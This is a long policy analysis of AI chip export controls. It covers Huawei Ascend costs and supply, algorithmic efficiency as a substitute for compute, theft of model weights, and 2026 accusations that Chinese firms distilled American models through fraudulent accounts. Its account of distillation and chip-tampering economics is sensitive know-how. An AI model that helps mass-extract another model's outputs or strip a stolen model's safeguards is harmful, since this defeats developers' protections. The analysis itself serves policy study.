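Training on the 950DT costs about the same as training on smuggled B300s if the 950DT runs at 30% utilisation, and about 50% more if it runs at 20%. A Chinese developer's choice between the two could therefore depend on how high a utilisation its engineers can reach with Huawei's software.

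The 950DT's price is uncertain too. Epoch AI assumed $20,000, and *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) values an order for 160,000 cards at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 each. At Reuters' price, the same order would cost about $6 billion. Reuters' figure is probably more accurate, because it comes from two people familiar with the pricing and reflects a price rise of 20% to 50% in two months. At $20,000 per card and 30% utilisation, the break-even would be about $75,700 instead of $121,700.

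A frontier training run also needs many thousands of chips to work together, and Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. A system due in late 2026 is designed to link up to 8,192 cards, and one planned for late 2027 would link 15,488, compared with 72 chips in one of Nvidia's current racks. Epoch AI points out that traffic between distant cards shares links that can become congested, so performance depends heavily on the workload and software. In July, Huawei publicly showed a version of the 8,192-card system with only 1,024 cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*.

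### What developers have trained on Chinese chips

DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips is the best-known failure with Chinese chips. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

At least one training effort has succeeded since then. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI, said in June 2026 that it had trained a model on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*. If each chip provided half an H100e, the cluster would have had a peak of 25,000 H100e, a quarter of the earlier example of a frontier cluster. The claim shows that large-scale training on Chinese chips is possible, but not how efficient the training was or how much engineering it took.

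DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that domestic chips are only two years behind American ones and that the only problem is insufficient production, not hardware or software, according to a Chinese-language summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. DeepSeek's purchasing plans suggest less confidence in the chips. It wants at least 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but Outlook Business reports that it plans to use them to run models, not currently to train them. Huawei says that its training tests have gone well and expects many Chinese developers to start training on the 950DT in 2027.

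### Running finished models

Chinese chips compare much better at inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. In the first stage, prefill, the chip processes the whole request at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and keeps rereading the model from memory, so memory speed often matters more than peak FLOPs. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, while the 950DT's faster memory suits decode.

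DeepSeek has published measurements showing that a 950DT delivers 30% to 40% of a B200's inference performance. Chinese media compared these with Nvidia's published results and concluded that the 950DT was slightly faster than an H200. The tests may not have used the same settings, and DeepSeek had heavily optimised its software for Huawei's chips. It has since released the inference code, which should reduce other companies' engineering costs.

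A 950DT costs $58,755 over two years, about half as much as a smuggled H200 at the October asking price. If it can do the work of an H200, matching one B200 would take 2.5 to 3.3 950DTs, which would cost $147,000 to $196,000. A governed B300 costs $87,500 over the same period. If the B300's inference performance is similar to a B200's, the break-even tampering cost is about $59,000 to $108,000 per B300, or $24,000 to $43,000 per H100e. The B300 is probably somewhat faster, which would raise these figures.

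A company that only wants to run models therefore has much less reason to tamper than one that wants to train them. At 30% utilisation, the break-even for training was $121,700 per H100e.

### How many chips Huawei can make

These prices matter only if buyers can get the chips. Epoch AI's median estimate has Huawei making 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, and the Wall Street Journal reports that Huawei expects to ship about that many. Most of these chips are fairly weak, so the total is only 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia.

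| Chip | Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese-made |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the United States restricted exports in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Reuters' sources say HBM on the grey market costs several times what buyers outside China pay, which is pushing up the price of Huawei's cards.

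Forecasts of Huawei's AI chip output in 2026 have varied widely. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) expected a shortage of HBM to cut output to about 300,000 chips unless smuggling or domestic production filled the gap. Huawei shipped 572,000 in the first half of 2026 alone, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026). Huawei appears to have avoided part of the shortage by using slower memory in the 950PR. An earlier Bloomberg report, reposted in MEXC News' *Huawei's aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia's market dominance*, gave a target of up to 1.6 million dies, which is enough for 800,000 910C chips because each uses two dies.

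The supply of Chinese HBM is even harder to estimate. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* calculates that Chinese makers could produce enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 chips comparable to an H100. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs is equivalent to only 120,000 H100e. Epoch AI counts only Huawei's share of the HBM, but this explains little of the difference, because it puts that share at 75% of the output of CXMT, the main Chinese producer.

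Recent reports support the lower figure. In September, TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) relayed a report that CXMT had begun small-scale production of an advanced type of HBM. In late November, Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. If Downing is right, even Epoch AI's estimate for the 950DT may be too high.

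Processor dies are the other possible bottleneck. SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and more of its dies have defects than those of foundries that can. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of dies work at 137 square millimetres but only 12% at 800. At the same defect rate, about 18% of dies the size of the 910C's (665 square millimetres) would work, compared with 35% at the 950's 400 square millimetres. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, the silicon disc that chipmakers cut into dies, so each wafer would yield more than three times as many good ones.

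At that illustrative yield and about 140 dies per wafer, Huawei would need roughly 3,600 wafers a month to make the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate. The Wall Street Journal put China's advanced wafer output at about 30,000 a month in 2025. Phone chips and other companies' AI chips also use those wafers, but the calculation supports Epoch AI's view that memory is the tighter limit. Liang disagrees, saying the limit is advanced wafer capacity. China plans to increase that capacity to more than 500,000 wafers a month by 2030.

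Huawei's next chip will not solve the memory problem. On 17 September 2026, Huawei said the Ascend 960 would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). That date is for the 960DT, and the 960PR is due to follow in the third quarter (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026).

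The 960DT should have twice the 950DT's peak performance, or about one H100e, but it needs 288 gigabytes of memory, three times what Epoch AI assumes for each of this year's 950DTs. The memory in 240,000 950DTs would therefore be enough for only 80,000 960DTs, and total compute would fall from 120,000 H100e to 80,000. The new chip could still be easier to use and cheaper to house, but launching it earlier would add compute only if Huawei got more memory. Huawei acknowledged at the same event that it could not meet domestic demand.

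### Waiting lists and subsidies

The 910C, which looks like the cheapest option in the cost table, had sold out by late August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). Demand for the 950DT rose sharply after the November export controls, and some companies that ordered it in the past two months will have to wait until the second half of 2027.

Delivery delays raise the cost of useful compute. Suppose a company needs compute for the next two years and its 950DTs arrive after one. It pays the same for the cards, servers and engineering but gets only half as much computing done in that period. At 30% utilisation, the cost per H100e of useful output rises from $156,700 to about $293,000. This is an upper limit, since the cards will still be usable after the two years.

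Even for a customer at the front of the queue, the list price understates the true cost. A small allocation of 910Cs, like a small allocation of licensed Nvidia chips, does not change the benchmark for the rest of the compute a company needs. If smuggled B300s are the cheapest source of the rest, the break-even is $122,500 per H100e rather than the $28,200 implied by the 910C's price. The allocated chips also have an opportunity cost, because the company could rent them out at market rates instead of using them.

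That rental value may be far above what the chips cost. Pravda.ru's *DeepSeek считает юани*, a weak source, estimates that a 950DT with DeepSeek's measured performance would earn about 118 yuan ($17.60) per hour at market prices. Even a quarter of that would bring in about $69,000 over two years, more than the $58,755 cost of buying and running the card. Buyers would then have good reason to pay more than the list price.

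Subsidies lower the buyer's costs. Suppose a local government pays 30% of the price of each 950DT. At 30% utilisation, the company's cost falls by about $29,800 per H100e, and its break-even drops from $121,700 to $91,900. The government pays the difference, so the compute is no cheaper for China as a whole. A defender trying to deter the company should therefore use the subsidised cost, but one trying to deter the Chinese state should use the full cost.

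Political pressure, like a subsidy, can lead Chinese companies to choose domestic chips. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned large AI companies that anyone who refused to use domestic chips was a traitor, and regulators privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia. A company that takes this pressure seriously may choose Huawei chips even when tampering with an American chip would be cheaper.

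### Do Chinese chips already make tampering unnecessary?

For companies that mainly run models and already have an allocation of Chinese chips, those chips may replace smuggled Nvidia ones. Huawei's chips run models well enough for DeepSeek to serve its users at scale, and a 950DT costs much less than the smuggled Nvidia chips it would replace. Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon also sell chips, and IDC figures reported by Exame give Huawei only 28% of accelerator shipments in China in the first half of 2026. If Chinese chips are enough for these companies, making American chips harder to tamper with would mostly prevent tampering by people who no longer need American chips.

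The case is much weaker for frontier training. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would take 200,000 950DTs, more than 60% of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Filling DeepSeek's smaller order could take more than a year. A company that needs the compute sooner has to get much of it elsewhere, so the cost of the other routes determines how much tamper resistance is useful against that company.

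A Chinese military laboratory could be an exception, because the state can have it supplied first. Getting 20,000 H100e would take 40,000 950DTs, about an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate for the year. The laboratory would have little reason to pay more than $82,500 to $200,000 per H100e to tamper with American chips for training, depending on how well it could use Huawei's chips. But the companies that would otherwise have received those 40,000 cards would still need compute, and some might then find tampering worthwhile.

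## Can better algorithms replace missing compute?

A company that can't get enough chips by any of these routes can try to do more with the chips it has. Researchers describe this with effective compute:

E = A × C

C is physical compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. If a new training method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, A doubles, and the same chips can train a model that previously needed twice as many. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because better training data also raises A.

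An actor that loses half its chips must double its algorithmic efficiency to make up for the loss. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, this takes log 2 ÷ log g years, which is 7.6 months at 3x a year and 4.6 months at 6x. An actor that loses 90% of its chips would need 25 months at 3x and 15 months at 6x. On these figures, a chip shortage seems to cause a fairly short delay.

### Gains the company would have had anyway

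This arithmetic leaves out the efficiency the company would have gained even with all its chips. Suppose it has 100,000 H100e and its efficiency grows 6x a year. After a year, it would have the equivalent of 600,000 of today's H100e. If it loses half its chips at the start, it ends the year with the equivalent of 300,000, which is more than it began with but half of what it would have had.

To close that gap within a year, the company's efficiency would have to grow 12x instead of 6x. To close it in two years, efficiency would have to grow about 8.5x a year. Only the growth beyond 6x a year substitutes for chips, and whatever the original growth rate, this extra growth has to make the company twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been.

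Efficiency gains can be compared with the other routes by their cost per H100e. Suppose a $1 billion research programme would raise efficiency by 20% for two years. For a company with 100,000 H100e, that is equivalent to another 20,000, at $50,000 each. Governed B300s cost $35,000 per H100e over the same period, so a company that could buy them freely would do that instead. For a company with only 50,000 H100e, the programme is equivalent to another 10,000, at $100,000 each. But if that company's only other option is smuggled B300s at $157,500 per H100e, the shortage makes the programme a good deal.

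The break-even tampering cost for those 10,000 H100e would then be $65,000 instead of $122,500. The company would still be 40,000 H100e short, and the benchmark for those would be smuggling unless the company found more research projects as good as this one. A company with only 5,000 H100e would get the equivalent of 1,000 more from the same programme, at $1 million each. Extra efficiency is therefore cheapest for companies that already have a lot of compute.

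There is little data on what gains in algorithmic efficiency cost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. The estimate is based on a public contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a very small language model. Interviews with contributors suggest that each 1% of speed-up costs about $2,500 in human work. AI agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. There seems to be no comparable public figure for a frontier model, where testing an idea costs far more.

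### How fast is efficiency improving?

For some time, the usual estimate was that algorithmic efficiency grew 3x a year. It came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covered 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The estimate therefore left out most of the recent improvement in post-training, which includes teaching models to reason before they answer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, still listed three sources that found efficiency doubling every six to eight months, or about 3x to 4x a year, but most newer estimates are of faster progress.

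Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. Their method treats a model's capability as:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here b stands for the quality of the developer's methods, and k measures how much capability rises with compute. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their main estimate of this factor is 6x a year, with a range of 2x to 50x.

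The range is wide because k is hard to measure. The main analysis estimates it from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families. If the true k were half as large, 6x a year would become 36x, and if it were twice as large, about 2.4x.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that worries about advanced AI, estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of a series of benchmark scores, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that score with the least training compute. The median across the scores is a 16x reduction a year, and a weighted average gives about 60x. The author's overall guess is 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

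Rates for individual scores ranged from about 2x to 30,000x a year, which shows how much a few unusual models can affect this method. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. The critic withdrew the claim after the author removed both models, which lowered the average to 44x and left the median at 16x. A harder objection to answer is that newer models may do well partly because their developers trained them with benchmarks in mind, or because they use more compute when answering.

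The post also compares two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to training efficiency improving about 40x a year. But it was more expensive to run because its answers used many more tokens.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated the gains from individual innovations. They removed or replaced parts of small language models, measured how much more compute the models then needed, and extrapolated the results to larger ones. They could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360x between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1x a year.

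| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Time to double efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x | 7.6 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations at frontier scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1x | 11 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark capability, leaving out models known to learn from other models | 6x | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI | Author's guess for all training | 10x | 3.6 months |
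| MIRI | Matching an existing capability, 2023–2025 | 16–60x | 2–3 months |

These figures don't all estimate the same thing, so averaging them would make little sense. MIRI's rate is the most relevant for a company that wants to copy what a frontier model could do last year. Part of that rate comes from training on stronger models' outputs, so it is a weaker guide to how fast the frontier itself is moving. For the frontier, Epoch AI's guess is 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. An interval that wide is probably appropriate, given how little anyone knows.

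### Why fewer chips can mean smaller gains

In the formula E = A × C, efficiency (A) and compute (C) are independent, so a company that loses half its chips keeps the same efficiency. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this is wrong, because some innovations raise efficiency much more in large training runs than in small ones.

Their main example is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to Transformers, which nearly all of today's language models use. In their small experiments, a Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A change in how developers divide compute between larger models and more data reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. Together,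 these two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. All the other improvements they counted contributed a combined factor of only 2.6.

For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, which is tiny by current standards, the total gain over the same period may have been only about 20x. If gains from future innovations followed a smooth curve between that figure and 3,360x, a company with half the compute would gain roughly a fifth less from similar innovations. It would have about 40% of the effective compute it would otherwise have had, instead of 50%. That extra loss is modest, but a company that lost nine-tenths of its chips would gain less than half as much from the same innovations.

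Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme version, in which capability equals min(A, C) × C. If A and C are both 100, capability is 10,000. Halving compute (C) cuts capability to 50 × 50 = 2,500, a quarter of the original, and better algorithms (A) can't raise it until the company gets more compute.

The evidence for scale dependence has a large gap. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so applying them to the largest runs of 2023 means extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, looked for a similar effect in published results and judged it negligible. Scale also can't explain all the progress, because models kept improving in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI thinks better data more likely explains that improvement.

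Finding new methods also takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100e divides them this way and then loses half. If it keeps 10,000 for final runs, it has 40,000 left for experiments, down from 90,000. Its next model might arrive on time, but later models might be worse because its researchers could test fewer ideas.

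Small experiments are only a partial solution. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. A method that looks useless on a small model could also be very valuable on a large one, and a company short of compute might never find out.

Cunningham and colleagues give a good reason not to assume that the historical pattern will continue. Developers may have found methods that favour large runs because they expected to do large runs. A company facing a long shortage would have more reason to look for methods that work well on small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. If it found them, the extra efficiency would count as a substitute for chips. A shortage that everyone expected to end soon would do much less to redirect research.

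### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In this case, σ is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, compute and research labour are substitutes. If it is below 1, they are complements, so extra researchers achieve little without extra compute. A standard formula for the total research effort from compute K and labour L is:

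F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ reflects how important compute is. Suppose compute and researchers matter equally at first (γ = 0.5, K = L = 1) and the company then loses half its research compute. If σ is 2.58, it needs 62% more researchers to keep its research effort constant. If σ is 1, it needs twice as many. If σ is 0.5 or lower, no number of extra researchers would be enough.

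*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ in two ways, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The baseline model gives 2.58, which makes researchers a good substitute for compute. The other model measures compute by how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and it gives −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

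Both results come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies devoted more of their spending to it, as they would if it could substitute for labor. But models grew so quickly that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for those experiments, which fits the view that computing power and labor are complements.

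The data aren't good enough to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. The estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that it was nine times as large. Whitfill and Wu warn that their result for frontier experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot over time. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed that σ was 1, which lies between the two results. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on substitution inconclusive.

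AI systems that do research need compute too, so using them doesn't avoid the problem. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A company with few chips has to choose between running more AI researchers and running more of the experiments they propose.

### Reaching a capability and keeping up with a rival

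How much efficiency helps also depends on the company's goal. If it wants a model with a particular ability, such as finding software flaws as well as today's best models can, it needs less compute every year. Ordinary efficiency gains count in full toward such a goal, even though they would have happened without a shortage.

The 757 H100s that a Chinese company can still rent without crossing the US threshold would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If algorithmic efficiency grows 6x a year, the same result will take 1/36 as many operations in two years, so the same chips could finish in about three and a half months. At 3x a year they would need 14 months, and at MIRI's lower rate of 16x about 15 days. The company would still need enough chips to run the model afterwards.

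Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a company needs by the same factor whether it smuggles, rents or tampers with them, so the break-even tampering cost per chip stays the same as long as the company's next-best route does. But a smaller order may fit within a cheap route that was previously too limited. If algorithms improve 6x a year, a task that needs 10,000 H100e today would need only 278 in two years. At today's prices, the company could then rent all 278 below the threshold for $4 an hour each, and its break-even tampering cost would fall from $122,500 per H100e to about $35,000.

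Tampering would also cost more per H100e for the smaller order. A $10 million method costs $1,000 per H100e when spread over 10,000, but $36,000 when spread over 278. Renting would now be cheaper even if applying the method to each chip cost nothing, unless someone else had already paid for the method.

If the company wants to keep up with a rival, what matters is the ratio of their effective compute:

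E₁/E₂ = (A₁/A₂) × (C₁/C₂)

If a company and its rival have the same algorithms, A₁/A₂ is 1 and the gap in their effective compute depends only on their chips. A company with 50,000 H100e has half the effective compute of a rival with 100,000, whether algorithmic efficiency grows 3x or 60x a year. The rival is also likely to buy more chips. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3x a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the rival's stock grew at that rate and the company's stayed the same, the gap would widen from 2x to 6.6x in a year.

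Better algorithms can make up for missing compute only if the rival with more chips doesn't have them. A company that publishes its methods, or whose employees take them elsewhere, lets its rival use the same improvement on more chips. Gundlach and colleagues argue that innovations that depend on scale also favour developers with more compute, so a smaller company could fall further behind even if both use the same methods.

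### Have algorithms outgrown hardware controls?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that a policy built around hardware no longer suits the technology. The British think tank's main example is DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American competitors. The paper attributes this to better memory management and synthetic data (training material that a model generated) rather than access to the best chips. Chatham House would keep export controls but add compute thresholds, checks on cloud customers and limits on access to the models themselves. Ansari also lists efficiency gains among the main threats to governing AI through compute.

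This argument is persuasive for fixed capabilities. A rule that applies to training runs above 10²⁶ operations will miss increasingly capable models as efficiency improves, and protecting the counter on the chip from tampering won't change that. Chips that are legal or already in China will eventually be enough to train a model as good as today's best.

DeepSeek's success is much weaker evidence about competition at the frontier, because it doesn't show what the company could have done with more chips. Chatham House itself accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. DeepSeek's later attempt to buy 160,000 Huawei cards also suggests that efficiency hasn't reduced its demand for hardware.

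Better algorithms also make each chip more valuable. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold, 10,000 unlocked chips can do what 60,000 could do before. This gives a company that competes on model size or sells access to its models more reason to want unlocked chips.

An increase in the value of compute raises the break-even cost of tampering only if the company has no other way left to get compute. The most it would pay to tamper is then the compute's value to it minus the price of the governed chip. In the earlier invented example, with a $30,000 governed chip and an H100e worth $80,000, that limit was $50,000. If better algorithms doubled the value to $160,000, the company would pay up to $130,000 to tamper.

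## Can stolen or distilled models replace missing compute?

A company that can't get enough chips to train a model could copy one that somebody else has trained. It could steal the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. It could distill the model by training its own model on the other's outputs. Or it could download a model whose developer gives the weights away. Each route provides a trained model but no computing power, so its value depends on what the company wanted the chips for.

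### What a copied model saves

AI developers use compute mainly to run experiments to find out which methods work, generate training data with existing models, do the final training run for the released model, and run finished models for users (inference).

OpenAI's spending in 2024 gives a rough idea of the shares. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute, about a tenth of it on final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference that year. Neither estimate separates data generation from experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* does, but only as a forecast of how a leading developer might divide its compute in 2027.

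| Use of compute | OpenAI, 2024 | Forecast for 2027 | What stolen or open weights save | What distillation saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | $4.5 billion (66%), including data generation | 35% | The experiments behind that model | Some of them |
| Data generation | Included above | 20% | The data behind that model | Much of it |
| Final training | $0.5 billion (7%) | 20% | All of it | Part of it |
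| Inference for users | $1.8 billion (26%) | 20% | Nothing | Nothing |

The forecast gives the remaining 5% or so to running AI systems that do research. Copying a model doesn't save that compute either.

Most of the potential saving is in experiments, because a copier doesn't have to repeat the ones that failed. If a competitor could learn everything OpenAI learned from its experiments in 2024, it would need only about a tenth of the research and development compute to produce the same models. But those savings apply only to the models it copies, so it would have to run its own experiments to develop a better one.

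If copying saves experiments, companies that copy should devote a larger share of their research compute to final training. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in two Chinese developers that published their spending before going public. MiniMax used 22.6% of its research compute for final training, more than twice OpenAI's share, but Z.ai (Zhipu) used only 12.3%. Without its video models, MiniMax's figure falls to about 12%. With only three companies and wide error margins, the comparison is weak evidence either way.

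Inference also seems to be taking a growing share of compute, which limits how much compute copying a model can save. OpenAI expected to spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. It has committed to about $50 billion for total compute in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple the 2025 budget. That suggests a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, with a little over half going to research and development, down from nearly three-quarters in 2024. These figures come from different estimates, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

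### Stealing the weights

The weights of a large model are easy to carry. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte. The engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur with 80 terabytes of data in their suitcases could have carried 80 such models instead.

The usual scale for how well a developer protects its weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report that Nevo, Lahav and colleagues published in 2024. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop:

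| Security level | Attacker the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

At the top level, the attacker might have 1,000 experts, several years and $1 billion. Petrie assumes the same budget for a secret project to unlock governed chips, so a state with that much money could consider either stealing a model or unlocking chips.

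When the American developer Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had strengthened its security against most non-government attackers, but it did not claim to be able to stop the most sophisticated state operations. Weights can also leak through a company's partners. In January 2024, an employee at a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked a model that Mistral had shared with that customer. The main American accusations of 2026 concern distillation, so they are poor evidence of how hard it is to steal a frontier model's weights.

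For a company that needs only one model, stealing it could be much cheaper than training it. Suppose a theft costs $100 million and obtains a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train. Performing that many operations on smuggled B300s would cost about $694 million, not counting experiments. The thief could also retrain the stolen model for other tasks and remove its safeguards.

However, a stolen model loses its advantage as newer ones appear. If it is four months ahead of the best free model, a company that wants it for that lead is paying $25 million for each month ahead. To stay ahead, the company would have to steal a new model every four months, at a cost of $300 million a year, and the developer would probably improve its security after the first theft. The company could instead improve the stolen model, but it would need compute for that.

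An attacker also needs chips to run the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding a terabyte of weights takes at least 13 of them. In practice, one copy would probably run on two servers with eight chips each, and a popular service would need thousands of copies.

### How distillation works

Distillation needs access to the stronger model's answers, but not to its weights. The company writes a large number of prompts, sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers. It discards the bad ones and trains its own model (the student) to reproduce the rest. In the simplest version, training adjusts the student to reduce:

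loss = −average of log p(next token in the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the answer so far)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the token the teacher produced. The loss is zero if the student predicts each of the teacher's tokens with certainty. Transcripts of the teacher's reasoning are especially valuable because the student can learn the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and the company can then use reinforcement learning to make highly graded answers more likely.

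The basic training step in distillation takes little compute. Suppose a company collects 151 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each, or about 1.5 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a student model that uses 30 billion parameters for each token would need about 2.7 × 10²³ operations. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation could finish in about eight days. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost about $15 million.

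Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips and so strengthens the case for export controls. The calculation above suggests this is only partly true, because the larger smuggling operations could easily get a thousand H100s. The argument is stronger for the rest of the process, because the student model needs a good base model to start from, reinforcement learning can take much more compute, and the company still has to run the finished model.

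### The accusations of 2026

American developers have accused Chinese ones of distilling their models since at least early 2025, but the accusations became much more detailed in 2026. TechInformed reports that on 12 February OpenAI sent a congressional committee a memo that accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work. Later that month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

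In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two senators, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives larger numbers and names seven Chinese companies.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
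|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one group |
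| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so their totals can't be added. The September report also accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude, and MiniMax of setting up a resale service to collect them, but it gives no totals for either.

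In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told federal agencies that mostly Chinese actors were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department also asked its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, TechRadar reports.

The most detailed official statement is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence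 advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies also dispute DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

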